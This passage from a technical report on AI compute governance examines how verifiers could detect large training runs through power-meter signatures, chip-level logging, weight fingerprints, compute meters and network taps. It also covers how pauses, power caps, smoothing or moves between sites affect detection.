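| 2 to 20 readings a second, no averaging | Nearly 100% |
| 20 readings a second, each averaged over 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| 20 readings a second, each averaged over 1 second | 32% |
| 1 reading a second, no averaging | 33% |
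| 1 reading every 2 seconds, no averaging | No better than chance |

The meter therefore needs to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. The second condition is easy to overlook, because a meter can report 20 times a second and still miss the beat. If the beat has frequency f and the meter averages over a time τ, the share of the swing that remains in the readings is:

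sin(πfτ) ÷ (πfτ)

If a site's power draw rises and falls once a second (1 Hz), averaging over half a second leaves 64% of the swing. Averaging over a full second leaves none of it, because every reading covers a complete rise and fall.

A meter that takes two readings a second can't record a beat above 1 Hz at its true frequency. A beat of 1.3 Hz would appear at 0.7 Hz, but the tracker can still find it there. Some meters filter out fast swings to prevent these false frequencies, and a meter with such a filter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole range up to 1.7 Hz. The swings must also reach the meter, and batteries or other power smoothing between the chips and the meter may prevent this.

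This is a modest specification, but ordinary monitoring may not meet it. At Meta's site, the power supply in each rack averages its readings over one second, and Meta's software records a value only every few seconds. Ardestani and colleagues explain that the circuit inside the supply sends a new reading every 0.1 seconds, so the hardware is fast enough, but the later processing removes the beat. A verifier would therefore need different settings rather than the existing logs, or preferably its own meter, since the operator controls the power supplies.

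### From five minutes to a whole day

A false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window would produce about three false alarms a day at a site that only serves models. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the windows into one running test.

The test compares each window's score with those of 5,000 simulated windows without a main training run, and calculates p, roughly the share that scored at least as high. It then converts p into a multiplier:

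e = 1 ÷ (2√p)

A window that scores in the top 1% has a p of 0.01 and a multiplier of 5. A typical window, which scores higher than half of the simulated ones, has a multiplier of about 0.7. The program multiplies the multipliers together as the day goes on and raises the alarm if the product exceeds 1,000. Five windows in the top 1% would be enough, since 5⁵ is 3,125. If each window scored higher than all 5,000 simulated ones, two windows, or ten minutes, would be enough. At a site that isn't training a model, the multipliers below 1 usually keep the product small.

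Mathematically, the test has at most a 0.1% chance of ever wrongly flagging a site, however long the verifier watches. In simulations of 2,000 days without a main training run, it raised three false alarms, which is consistent with that limit. The limit assumes that false alarms in different windows are unrelated, but at a real site, a faulty cooling system might cause a misleading pattern for weeks. The verifier would therefore have to calibrate the test at the site first.

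### When the operator tries to hide the beat

Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways to hide training from the meter, assuming that the operator knew exactly how the detector worked. They tried each at several strengths, for a total of 46 settings. The tracker detected at least 95% of runs in 43 of them. Simple tests that looked for a fixed frequency did much worse, missing up to 88% of runs.

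The strongest attempt hid training in 73% of five-minute windows. The running test caught 44% of these runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Almost all of the remaining 13% would have escaped however long the verifier watched, because their windows looked too much like serving for the evidence to build up. Another method hid training in 55% of windows, but the test caught every such run within six hours.

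Hiding the training also took much more compute. In small training experiments, the strongest attempt needed 93% more to produce an equally good model, and the one that the test always caught within six hours needed 267% more. Some further tuning reduced the 93% to 81%. If the 93% figure held for large runs, a 10²⁶ FLOP run that took 96 days would need about 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 185 days. The extra compute would count towards a compute threshold, and the operator would be exposed to other kinds of detection for about twice as long.

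These overhead figures are the weakest part of the results. They come from a 30-million-parameter model on a single chip, and Llama 3 405B is more than 10,000 times larger. The researchers acknowledge that the overhead may be different at large scale and that someone might find a better way to conceal training. Their simulations show that a determined operator would find it much harder to hide from a wandering-beat detector than from a simple one.

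### Other loads that look like training

The meter detects a repeating pattern of power use, which loads other than training can also cause. The researchers tested three more elaborate classifiers on five loads that did not come from training. These included a non-AI program with a similar cycle, a power controller that switched up and down, and a serving site whose requests arrived in regular pulses. All three classifiers labelled all five loads as training at least 97% of the time.

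Another of the five programs went through every step of training and then threw away the new weights. Its power draw is identical to that of real training, so neither a faster meter nor a better classifier could tell the two apart. An operator who wants to hide training would have no reason to run such a program, but it shows that power readings alone can never prove that a model is learning.

A more practical concern is that things other than training can produce regular power patterns. Some serving, such as running a model on a large batch of stored documents, is fairly regular. Hardware can also be a source. When Kimpson and colleagues measured an A100 chip, its power-management system caused a fluctuation between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz whenever the load varied. Across a large site, such fluctuations should mostly cancel out, because each chip's controller works independently.

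Gravitational-wave researchers also get false signals from their instruments, and they keep lists of the known ones. A verifier could make such a list for each data centre, but would need access to its equipment. An alarm is therefore better treated as a reason to inspect a site than as proof of a violation.

### Which runs the method would miss

The simulations assume about one step per second, but some large runs are much slower. In Meta's test on 98,304 GPUs, a step usually took about 20 seconds, or 0.05 Hz, which is far below the range the tracker searches. Shorter cycles within each step might still be visible, but the simulations do not include them. Kimpson and colleagues point out that the verifier can search lower frequencies by using longer frames. If everything took 20 times as long, each five-minute window would last 100 minutes, which is still short compared with a run that lasts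 months.

The method also depends on chips working in step. In low-communication training, the chips within each site normally still train synchronously, so a meter there should probably detect a regular pattern in power use. Fully asynchronous training is harder to recognise. In one test, the three classifiers detected between 47% and 100% of it.

Reinforcement learning may be a larger gap in detection, because the machines that generate attempts should use power much as machines serving a model do. In a run like INTELLECT-2, where these machines did most of the computing, a meter might detect only the smaller part of the work.

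Even a correct detection does not reveal how much compute a run has used. A site may have permission to train small models, and the beats in their power draw would also trigger the detector. To tell whether a run was above a legal threshold, the verifier would also need to know its size, and power readings are a poor guide to that. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings only weakly limit the amount of hidden computation.

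## What do pauses, power caps and batteries do to the training signal?

A pause removes the training signal only during the pause, and a power cap makes the signal weaker and slower but usually leaves it detectable. Batteries and other power smoothing are a bigger problem for a verifier because they are meant to remove the same once-a-second swings that the facility-meter tracker detects. The tracker's simulations assume that power reaches the meter unchanged.

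### Pauses

When an operator pauses a run, the chips stop working in step and the iteration cadence disappears, but the stop and restart are themselves visible. *EasyRider* reports that a large cluster can shed 80–95% of its load in a fraction of a second when a job stops, restarts or saves a checkpoint. A sudden drop doesn't prove that the site was training, though, because an operator could switch off a serving cluster just as abruptly.

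A pause also only slightly weakens the running test that combines evidence from many five-minute windows. A window without training multiplies the accumulated evidence by about 0.82 on average, while a window of clear training multiplies it by about 35. If the paused site looked like an ordinary site without a main training run, a four-hour pause (48 windows) would shrink the evidence about 10,000-fold. A run that would normally set off the alarm in ten minutes would then need about 25 minutes after the pause, but it would probably have set off the alarm before the pause.

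### Power caps

A power cap shrinks the swings in a chip's power use. It limits power while the chip is calculating but has little effect while the chip is waiting for data, when it already uses less. If a chip draws 1,200 watts while calculating and 240 watts while waiting, a 1,000-watt cap reduces the swing from 960 watts to 760, or by about a fifth. If the chip drew more power while waiting, the swing would be smaller and the same cap would remove a larger share of it.

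The cap also makes each step longer. Ardestani and colleagues projected that lowering the power limit on Meta's GB200 chips from 1,200 watts to 1,000 would slow them by 5%, and lowering it to 900 would slow them by 12%. At 900 watts, a run that normally completes 0.9 steps per second would complete about 0.79. Even the slowest run in the tracker's simulations, at 0.5 steps per second, would stay within the range the tracker searches.

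Kimpson and colleagues also simulated runs with a smaller gap between the high-power and low-power phases, and the tracker detected every one. If the simulations are realistic, a moderate power cap is therefore unlikely to hide a run.

Power caps can start and end during a run. Meta's control software, Dimmer, averages power over seven seconds and, when a piece of power equipment reaches 97% of its capacity, gradually lowers the limits on all the racks that share it. If those racks hold only part of a training job, capping them can still change the beat of the whole run, but the tracker can follow the change.

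### Why grids want steadier power

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, explains why power swings worry grid operators. Parts of the grid have natural frequencies at which they tend to oscillate. If a data centre's power swings at one of these frequencies, each swing can add to the last, and the oscillation can grow until it damages equipment.

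Long transmission lines can oscillate below 1 Hz, neighbouring generators at about 1 to 2.5 Hz, and turbine shafts at about 7 Hz and above. In a recording from a large training job, the power swings were strongest between 0.2 and 3 Hz, a range that includes every frequency the tracker searches.

In January 2019, a faulty generating unit in Florida caused a power oscillation of about 200 megawatts at its source, which continued until the unit's operators took the unit out of service. The oscillation caused no serious disruption, but Choukse and colleagues warn that large training jobs could produce bigger swings.

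Utilities can limit how quickly a site's power rises or falls and how much it fluctuates at particular frequencies. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) describes a move towards making such limits a condition of grid connection. Many honest operators will need to smooth their power draw to comply, so smoothing is not evidence that an operator is hiding something.

### How smoothing works

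An operator can smooth a site's power draw by giving the chips extra work, setting a minimum power level for them, or storing energy.

#### Filler work

The chips can do useless calculations while they wait for data, which keeps their power high. Microsoft's Firefly system slowed training by less than 5% but needed to monitor the chips every millisecond. Meta uses a simpler program that runs all the time and backs off when training needs the chip. It can draw nearly 800 watts per chip and slows training by less than 3%. Ardestani and colleagues report that when Meta used it on a region-scale training cluster, it completely removed the training pulses from the power readings.

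Cloud providers use filler work too. Oracle says in *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* that it chose a software method partly because it could deploy the method quickly on existing machines.

#### A power floor

NVIDIA's GB200 chips have a built-in setting that stops their power from falling below a chosen level during a job. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, a floor at 90% of the chip's rated power increased energy use by 10.5%. Even with this floor, power could still swing by up to 20% of the rated level, because the chips can briefly exceed their rated power by 10%.

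#### Storage

A battery or capacitor charges while the chips wait and discharges while they calculate. Unlike filler work, this wastes little energy. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) explains that capacitors suit power swings shorter than a second and batteries suit longer ones.

NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes power supplies with 65 joules of capacitor storage per chip, enough to cover a 1,000-watt swing for 0.065 seconds or a 200-watt swing for about a third of a second. In a test on a rack training a language model, the new supplies removed most of the swings from the rack's grid-side power and reduced its peak by 30%. The same hardware raises power gradually when a job starts. When a job stops suddenly, the chips keep burning power for a while and then reduce it gradually, so the grid-side meter would record a slope instead of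 a sudden drop.

Batteries can smooth much slower changes. The *EasyRider* prototype turned an 80% drop in a rack's power into a decline over tens of seconds. For a regular swing with frequency f, a system that smooths power over a characteristic time τ leaves this share of the swing:

1 ÷ √(1 + (2πfτ)²)

If τ is ten seconds and the power swing repeats once a second, 1.6% of the swing remains, so a 21-megawatt swing would shrink to about 0.3 megawatts.

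*Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of parts for a similar 10-kilowatt prototype at $3,500. At that price per kilowatt, smoothing would cost about $490 for a chip that draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. That would be small compared with the price of the chip, so storage could become common even where the grid operator doesn't require it.

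NVIDIA says its newer Vera Rubin racks also have built-in power smoothing. Wear is one obstacle, since Oracle says the smoothing features in some NVIDIA racks last only one or two years, depending on use. Choukse and colleagues were more optimistic about the GB200's version, calling its expected life reasonable compared with the five years a chip typically lasts.

### Where the meter has to sit

A verifier can avoid the smoothing effect of storage by metering power between the storage and the chips. NVIDIA's test is direct evidence for this. Charts in the Chinese edition, *新的 GB300 NVL72 功能如何为 AI 提供稳定的动力*, show that with the new power supply, power is much smoother on the grid side but still spikes on the chip side.

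Kimpson and colleagues suggest metering the storage itself as another option. To flatten the site's power draw, the storage has to charge and discharge in time with the training steps, so its own power flow follows the same rhythm as the training.

| Type of smoothing | Where it acts | Where a power meter could still find the beat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Site battery | Near the grid connection | Between the battery and the buildings, or on the battery |
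| Rack battery or capacitors | In or beside the rack's power supply | Between the storage and the chips, or on the storage |
| Power floor | In the chip | Anywhere upstream, if the remaining swing is large enough |
| Filler work | In the chip | Possibly nowhere |

Storage in the racks is the least convenient option for a verifier, but Choukse and colleagues recommend it because it protects all the equipment between the rack and the grid. Meta's site has roughly 2,300 racks, based on about 83,000 chips at 36 per rack. Metering every rack would be far more intrusive than putting one meter on each of the site's five buildings.

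Metering a random sample of racks might be enough to find a large run. If a run used a tenth of the racks and the verifier metered 50 racks chosen at random, the chance of missing the run entirely would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This assumes the operator does not know which racks have meters and each meter reliably detects training.

Filler work is harder to get around because it steadies the chip's own power draw, so moving the meter closer doesn't help. A faster sensor might still distinguish filler from real training, but apparently no one has published a test of this. An agreement could instead require the operator to turn off filler work during short inspections, if the grid operator allowed it.

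Partial smoothing reduces detection much less than near-complete smoothing. When Kimpson and colleagues simulated a power supply that removed half the power swing near the training frequency, the tracker's detection rate fell by no more than two percentage points. When the supply removed 90–100% of the swing, the rate fell to between 45% and 63% in the worst cases.

### Learning what permitted work looks like

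A sensor on a chip's own power cable sits between the chip and any energy storage in the rack. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used one to test a detector that learns only the work an operator has declared and flags anything else. The detector needs no examples of AI training, but the operator has to declare everything the chip will do.

Kimpson clamped a current sensor around the supply cable of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity at about 200,000 readings a second. The chip ran a language model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The declared work was generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle. Other recordings contained undisguised training, training disguised in five ways, and programs unrelated to AI.

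The detector works in three steps:

1. It divides the recording into five-second windows and calculates 25 features of each. These describe the pattern of the current and ignore its overall height.
2. It gives each window a score for how unusual it is compared with the declared work it has learned. The method, an isolation forest, repeatedly splits the data at random. Unusual windows take fewer splits to separate from the rest.
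3. It compares the score with an alarm level, which Kimpson set using separate recordings of declared work so that 5% of their windows would exceed it. An alarm starts when three out of five consecutive windows are above the level.

The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained disguised training. Kimpson then ran it continuously over a day of recordings with 188 complete episodes of training hidden among serving work. The episodes lasted from five seconds to four minutes. The detector caught all of them, with a median delay of three seconds.

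The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was serving for less than half an hour of that time and idle for the rest. It raised no alarms during serving, but such a short test is consistent with a true rate of up to about six false alarms per hour of serving.

#### When the reference recordings are wrong

The detector depends on two sets of recordings, one to learn what declared work looks like and one to set the alarm level. Kimpson tested what happened when these sets were incomplete.

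| What the detector learned | What set the alarm level | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generating text, reading prompts, idle | Generating text, idle | Caught all 188 hidden episodes |
| Generating text only | Generating text only | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Generating text only | Generating text, idle | Missed all 188 episodes, with no alarms on declared work |

When neither set included idle time, the detector flagged idle periods as undeclared work. The detector was useless, but its constant alarms made the fault obvious.

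The silent failure is more dangerous. The detector had not learned what idle time looked like, so it gave idle windows very high scores. Those windows were among those used to set the alarm level, which rose above the scores for hidden training. The detector then missed all of the hidden training, but it seemed to work well because it raised no false alarms.

Training during the reference recordings could also make the detector unable to flag training, without causing alarms. Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier witness the recordings and later test the detector with known training. In one such test, the working detector flagged 100% of the training windows and the silently failing one flagged 0.17%. This check can still miss some faults, because a detector may flag ordinary training but not training that closely resembles declared work.

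#### What flexible sites would have to record

Kimpson tested training under a power cap, but not declared work under one. A cap changes the timing of a chip's work as well as how much current it draws, so a detector trained only on full-power serving might mistake capped serving for undeclared work.

The results therefore imply that a flexible site must declare every reduced-power state and record it under supervision, though Kimpson did not test this directly. A site that generates text and reads prompts at four power levels each, and is sometimes idle, would have nine states to record, and filler work and power floors could add more. The detector would have to be trained on recordings of every state. Using recordings of a new state only to set the alarm level could cause the same silent failure as idle time did.

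One session for each state would probably not be enough. In another test, a detector trained on about four minutes of text generation flagged 29% of the same work on other days. The operator could make the task easier by using a few fixed power levels instead of adjusting power continuously.

As with the facility meter, an alarm would not prove that the chip was training. The alarm was on for 99.8% of the time that the chip ran undeclared non-AI programs. At a flexible site, a power cap that the operator forgot to declare might also trigger it. The method has been tested on only one chip.

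### Comparing energy with declared work

Energy accounting uses the total energy a chip consumes instead of how its power draw varies over time. Smoothing the power doesn't hide this total. Every operation takes some energy, so a verifier can check whether the declared work explains the total. This is difficult because the energy per operation varies with the number format, the values in the calculation, and the chip's clock speed and voltage.

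In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues divide the measured energy into three parts:

Energy = declared operations × energy per declared operation + hidden operations × energy per hidden operation + overhead

Overhead is the energy the chip uses for anything other than calculation. The verifier knows the total and the number of declared operations, but has only a range for each of the other quantities. The most hidden work that the energy reading could allow is:

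Hidden operations = (declared operations × range of energy per operation + range of overhead) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

On an NVIDIA A100, a declared operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and a hidden one could take as little as 0.51. Overhead power could vary by 41.2 watts. Even if the operator declares that the chip is idle, this variation alone leaves room for:

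41.2 W ÷ (0.51 × 10⁻¹² J) ≈ 8.1 × 10¹³ operations per second

That is about 26% of the chip's peak speed for the declared number format. More declared work adds uncertainty about energy but leaves less time for hidden work. The worst case is a chip whose declared work uses 42% of its peak speed. The hidden work could then equal 1.16 times what the chip could do at full speed in the declared format, because the chip is faster in simpler number formats.

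This table shows how the limit falls as the verifier learns or assumes more. Each row keeps the conditions of the rows above it, except that the second row leaves the clock speed unknown.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work it cannot rule out, as a share of the chip's capacity |
| --- | --- |
| Energy used, declared operations and their number format | 1.16 |
| Energy per declared operation, from re-running the work without knowing the operator's clock speed | About 1 |
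| The same, at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as two tested language-model workloads | 0.071 |
| The chip stays warm, with its work in memory | 0.059 |

These are upper limits, and a real operator might not be able to reach them. However, Kimpson and colleagues showed on a real chip that hidden work equal to 41% of its capacity could pass the basic check. At that rate, 100 days of monitoring could miss the equivalent of 41 days of work at full speed. They measured only the A100 and give no formula for a whole site.

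#### Does frequent curtailment loosen the limit?

Kimpson and colleagues did not study curtailed sites, but their formula suggests that pauses would not loosen the basic limit for an ordinary training site. At 40% utilisation, typical of large runs, the limit is 1.11, which is close to the worst case. It falls to 0.26 while the chips are idle, and almost to zero if the operator switches them off. Four idle hours a day would therefore lower the average to about 0.97.

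Pauses affect the strictest limit more, because it depends on the chip staying warm. The A100's idle power ranged from 63 watts before it had loaded any work to 96 watts just after a heavy job. If pauses let the chip cool and the verifier had to allow for that whole range, the limit would rise from 0.059 to 0.071.

Power caps could loosen the limit much more. A cap lowers the clock speed and voltage, which changes the energy per operation, so a verifier that re-runs the declared work must know the clock speed at every power level. If the verifier doesn't, the limit rises from 0.34 to about 1. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack might be able to measure the clock speed, but no method is ready to use.

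Filler work uses energy without advancing the declared job. If it raised a site's energy use by 10%, the verifier would have to check how much filler the chips had run or allow for the extra energy without checking, which would leave more room for hidden work.

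## What do checks built into or attached to chips see when a run stops or moves?

Power smoothing hides a run's pattern of power use from a meter, but it doesn't change what is in the chips' memory or the data they exchange. Checks that record this memory or data directly could track a run through pauses and moves, and some could also establish how much compute it used. Most of these checks are still proposals, and they work only on chips the verifier knows about.

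### Fingerprints of the weights

A chip that takes part in training has to hold some of the model's current weights in its memory. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed using those weights to identify the run, since no other run is at all likely to produce the same numbers. The scheme has six steps:

1. At random moments, each chip's firmware (its built-in software) briefly freezes the chip and copies the weights in its memory to the operator's storage.
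2. The firmware calculates a hash of the copy. This is a short fingerprint that changes if any of the weights change, but does not reveal them. The firmware stores it where the operator cannot alter it, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
3. The developer keeps a record of every run, containing the settings, the training data in order and a series of checkpoints.
4. The developer reports the chips' fingerprints to the verifier, along with hashes of the matching training records.
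5. Inspectors choose chips at random. They check each chip's serial number, read its log and look for signs of tampering, either on site or at a neutral location.
6. The developer loads the actual records onto a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster re-runs a few segments of training and checks that they lead to approximately the logged weights.

If the record is genuine, the cluster can also use it to calculate the run's total compute and report the result without revealing the model. The chips in the first step have to log at random moments because an operator who knew when a chip would log could prepare for it.

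Logging slows training a little because each chip freezes while it logs a fingerprint, and in synchronous training all the other chips have to wait for it. At Shavit's example rate of one fingerprint per chip every ten days, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every nine seconds. If each freeze lasted a tenth of a second, the run would lose about 1% of its time. The verifier could reduce this loss by having chips log less often. At a tenth of the example rate, 63% of the chips in a 100-day run would still log at least one fingerprint.

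### How many chips to inspect

Suppose that a fraction k of all the chips took part in a run and that each of them has logged a fingerprint. If inspectors examine s chips chosen at random, the chance that they miss the run is:

(1 − k)^s

If 1% of the chips took part in the run, the chance that 459 inspections all miss it is 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or just under 1%. Finding a run of the same size in a larger pool takes more inspections, because the run uses a smaller share of the chips.

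Shavit's own formula also accounts for chips that have not logged anything and for inspections that continue during the run. For a 90% chance of detecting a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP within 30 days of its end, it gives about 60 inspections a year in a pool of 100,000 H100s and about 6,000 in a pool of 10 million.

Finding a run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world would take roughly 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector carried out 1,000 a year, that would require 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had 280 for nuclear sites in 2021. The estimate assumes a world stock equivalent to about 30 million H100s. Epoch AI counted about half that at the end of 2025, so the stock could soon exceed the assumed figure.

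A fingerprint from before a run reached the legal threshold isn't evidence of a violation, because the developer could have stopped there. Shavit's guarantee therefore covers only runs that use at least twice the threshold compute. The verifier can compensate by planning inspections as if the threshold were half as high.

#### What moving does to the odds

When a run moves to different chips, it leaves fingerprints on more of them, so k rises. But some chips may leave the run before they log anything. If chips log f times a day on average, the chance that a chip logs at least once in t days is 1 − e^(−ft).

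The table below applies this to a run that uses 1,000 chips at a time, from a pool of 100,000, for a total of 100 days. The calculation is an illustration and does not come from Shavit's paper. It uses the example logging rate and assumes one round of inspections after the run ends.

| Schedule | Different chips used | Share of those chips with a fingerprint | Share of the pool with a fingerprint | Inspections for a 99% chance |
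| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No moves | 1,000 | almost 100% | 1.0% | 459 |
| Moves once, after 50 days | 2,000 | 99% | 2.0% | 230 |
| Moves every 10 days | 10,000 | 63% | 6.3% | 71 |
| Moves every day | 100,000 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 47 |

The run produces about 10,000 fingerprints on any of these schedules. Moving it spreads them over more chips, which makes them easier to find. Shavit proves that spreading a run over more chips never lowers the chance of detection, even if the run uses each chip only briefly. The proof depends on chips logging at random times. If they logged at fixed intervals, a run that used a chip for less than one interval might leave no fingerprint on it.

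Stretching the run also has little effect on the chance of detection. Using half as many chips for twice as long halves k but doubles the number of inspection rounds during the run. In the 1% example, the chance of missing the run rises only from 0.99% to 1.00%. Shavit finds that even stretching a run to 100 times its original length lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%.

Pauses should have no effect, because a chip logs in proportion to the time it spends on the run, and its earlier fingerprints remain.

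Moving a run makes it harder to find only if some of the new chips are outside the pool the inspectors sample. Suppose ten companies have 100,000 chips each and a run uses 100 chips from each company. An inspector who examines 459 chips at one company has only a 37% chance of finding the run. Shavit proposes treating all the companies' chips as one pool. A 99% chance of detection would then take about 4,600 inspections in total, or 460 per company.

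### Joining the segments into one history

A verifier can tell from a fingerprint that a chip worked on a model, but needs the training record to tell how much work came before. The record is a chain of checkpoints, in which training from one checkpoint on the listed data should lead to the next. A pause falls between two segments of the chain. The checkpoint the operator saved before the pause should be identical to the one it loaded afterwards, so the verifier can compare their hashes even if the run resumed months later on another continent.

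If a link is missing, the later segment begins from weights with no history. Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that a known program generates from a short seed. The verifier could then tell that the segment was not a new run, because its starting weights would not match any such seed. But it could not tell how much compute had gone into those weights. Two segments of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP are each below California's threshold, but their total exceeds it if they belong to the same run.

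A missing link could mean a violation or just a lost file. When a finding is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest asking for an explanation first, then investigating more closely, and only later demanding a temporary shutdown or imposing penalties. A developer who started from another company's published model would have a legitimate gap, so the rules would need to accept that company's record or make an exception.

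Re-running random segments is a poor way to check the joins between segments, because a long record has few joins and a random sample will probably miss them. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend adding a test of every segment that takes little compute.

#### What a flexible run would have to record

The verifier would need to know which chips a moved run used at each stage. Different chips round numbers differently, so a re-run on another type can drift from the original. Shavit suggests having a trusted cluster for each type of chip. An elastic run would probably also have to record which groups contributed to each step, because the trusted cluster needs that information to reproduce the update.

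The records could be very large. A trillion-parameter run that kept a 15-terabyte checkpoint every half hour for 100 days would accumulate 72,000 terabytes. Keeping one a day would reduce this to 1,500 terabytes but make each segment a full day of training. A trusted cluster of 1,000 chips would take about 50 hours to repeat a half-hour segment of a run on 100,000 similar chips, and 100 days to repeat a full-day segment.

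The least developed part of the scheme is proving that a record is genuine. The test has to reject false records from an operator who knows the true history and is willing to use more compute to forge them than the run used. Shavit found only rules of thumb for a simpler version of the problem, and researchers had already defeated some of them. Baker and colleagues list further tests, such as checking whether a model remembers its most recent training data unusually well, but say researchers have done only limited experiments on them.

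Reinforcement learning is even harder to check. A developer can commit to the training data before a run starts as a safeguard, but in reinforcement learning the model generates much of that data during the run. Weight fingerprints still suit this stage better than power meters do, because the machines that generate the model's attempts at tasks hold a copy of the weights and could log fingerprints, even though their power use looks like serving.

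### Other ways to monitor chips

Flexible training affects each mechanism differently.

| Mechanism | Effect of pausing | Effect of moving | Effect of splitting | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight fingerprints | None | Easier to detect, if the new chips are in the pool | Same as moving | Proposal |
| Signed compute meters | None | Verifier must add up readings from both sites | Same as moving | Ordinary counters exist, secure ones are a proposal |
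| Time-limited licences | Uses up licensed time | New chips need licences | Chips at every site need licences | Proposal |
| Limits on connections between chips | None | New cluster needs approval | Slow links may escape the limit | Proposal |
| Location checks | Chips that are off cannot reply | None | None | Proposal |
| Network taps at the edge of a site | None | Should record the checkpoint at both sites | Should record every exchange | Design without a hardware demonstration |

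#### Signed compute meters

A compute meter counts the operations a chip performs and signs the total so nobody can change it unnoticed. NVIDIA's H100 already has counters for operations and data traffic, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, but engineers designed them for debugging, not to resist tampering by the chip's owner.

A secure meter would need new hardware. One design puts 10,000 small security blocks on each chip. Each block has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up at most 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. No working prototype exists, and the paper cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years. Getting enough of the new chips into use would take about four more years.

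A meter counts total operations, so it stops during a pause and continues afterwards. If the run moves, its compute is split between two sets of chips, whose counters also include other jobs. The signed readings would therefore have to identify the run as well as the number of operations. They would also include work that the run repeated after failures, which may not count towards a legal threshold.

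#### Time-limited licences

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes chips that work only while they hold a valid cryptographic licence. A licence could expire after a certain time or a certain number of operations. A pause uses up some of a time-based licence but none of an operation-based one. If the 10²⁶ FLOP run in the earlier example stopped for four hours a day, it would need 116 days of time-based licences instead of 96.

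Moving the run to unlicensed chips would require a new licence request, which would give the issuer a record of the move. If the new chips already had licences for other work, the issuer might not learn of the move.

#### Limits on connections between chips

O'Gara and colleagues also suggest encrypting the connections between chips so that only approved chips can communicate. This could prove which chips belong to a cluster or limit how many can work together. The system would have to approve replacement chips quickly, since chips in very large clusters fail often.

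Splitting a run across clusters is the difficult case, because low-communication training can work over slow links. A limit on the fast connections inside a data centre would not stop several permitted clusters from exchanging occasional updates over an ordinary network.

#### Location checks

Signals take time to travel, so a chip's response time limits how far away it can be. A trusted server sends the chip a random message and measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away by fibre. A radio signal travels about 50% faster, so a cautious verifier might allow 1,500 kilometres. Network congestion can make the chip seem further away than it is, but not closer.

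O'Gara and colleagues present location checks mainly as a way to enforce export controls. The checks would not detect a run moving between sites, because the operator copies the checkpoint and leaves the chips where they are. They could still help inspectors keep an accurate list of chips to sample. At a site that cuts its power on request, some chips would not answer because they were switched off, so the rules would have to allow for missed responses.

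#### Network taps

A network tap copies or records data as it passes along a cable. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting taps on every link between a data centre and the outside world.

The device overwrites the parts of each packet that could carry hidden information, hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator stores the data. The verifier can later pick a hash and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it without showing it to the verifier. Passive optical splitters let each side observe what the device sends, so neither has to trust the other's processors.

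Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The design is for sites that serve models to customers, but when a training run moves, its checkpoint has to leave one site and enter another, so taps at both should record it too.

The size of a checkpoint transfer might not attract attention. In the paper's example, a serving site has 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second and send about 200 bytes per token. That is 80 gigabytes per second, so a 6-terabyte checkpoint would equal only 75 seconds of normal traffic. The verifier would need to challenge the right hashes to learn what the data was. The transfer would be much more noticeable at a site that only trained models.

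Splitting a run would create far more data to store. In the earlier example of two sites training a 405-billion-parameter model, each site sends 810 gigabytes per step. If a step took 20 seconds, each site would have to store about 3,500 terabytes a day in case of a challenge. Exchanging updates every 100 steps would reduce this to about 35 terabytes a day. The rules for an ordinary split run would therefore need to let the operator keep only a sample of the data or recreate it when challenged.

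Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, about 40 megabits per second could still leave a fully used serving site undetected. At that rate, the 6-terabyte checkpoint would take two weeks to send. Even the lowest link speed that Streaming DiLoCo needed in simulation is 25 times as high, so this leak threatens the secrecy of finished models more than it threatens the detection of split runs.

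A run that stays within one site leaves a bigger gap, because a tap at the site's edge would not record it until its results left. Taps between servers could record the work directly, but Baker and colleagues note that each tap would have to handle around 100 gigabytes of traffic per second. That would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the taps would have to record random samples. Taps between individual chips would record more of the work, but installing them would require modifying some of the most advanced and proprietary parts of the hardware.

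### Six layers of verification

No single mechanism does everything a verifier needs. The verifier has to confirm that the operator's declarations are accurate and that the declared work follows the rules, and rule out large undeclared uses of known chips and large groups of hidden chips. Baker and colleagues propose six layers, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks.

| Layer | Evidence | Main difficulty |
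| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in chips | Signed records of the chip's work | Operators may be able to defeat them |
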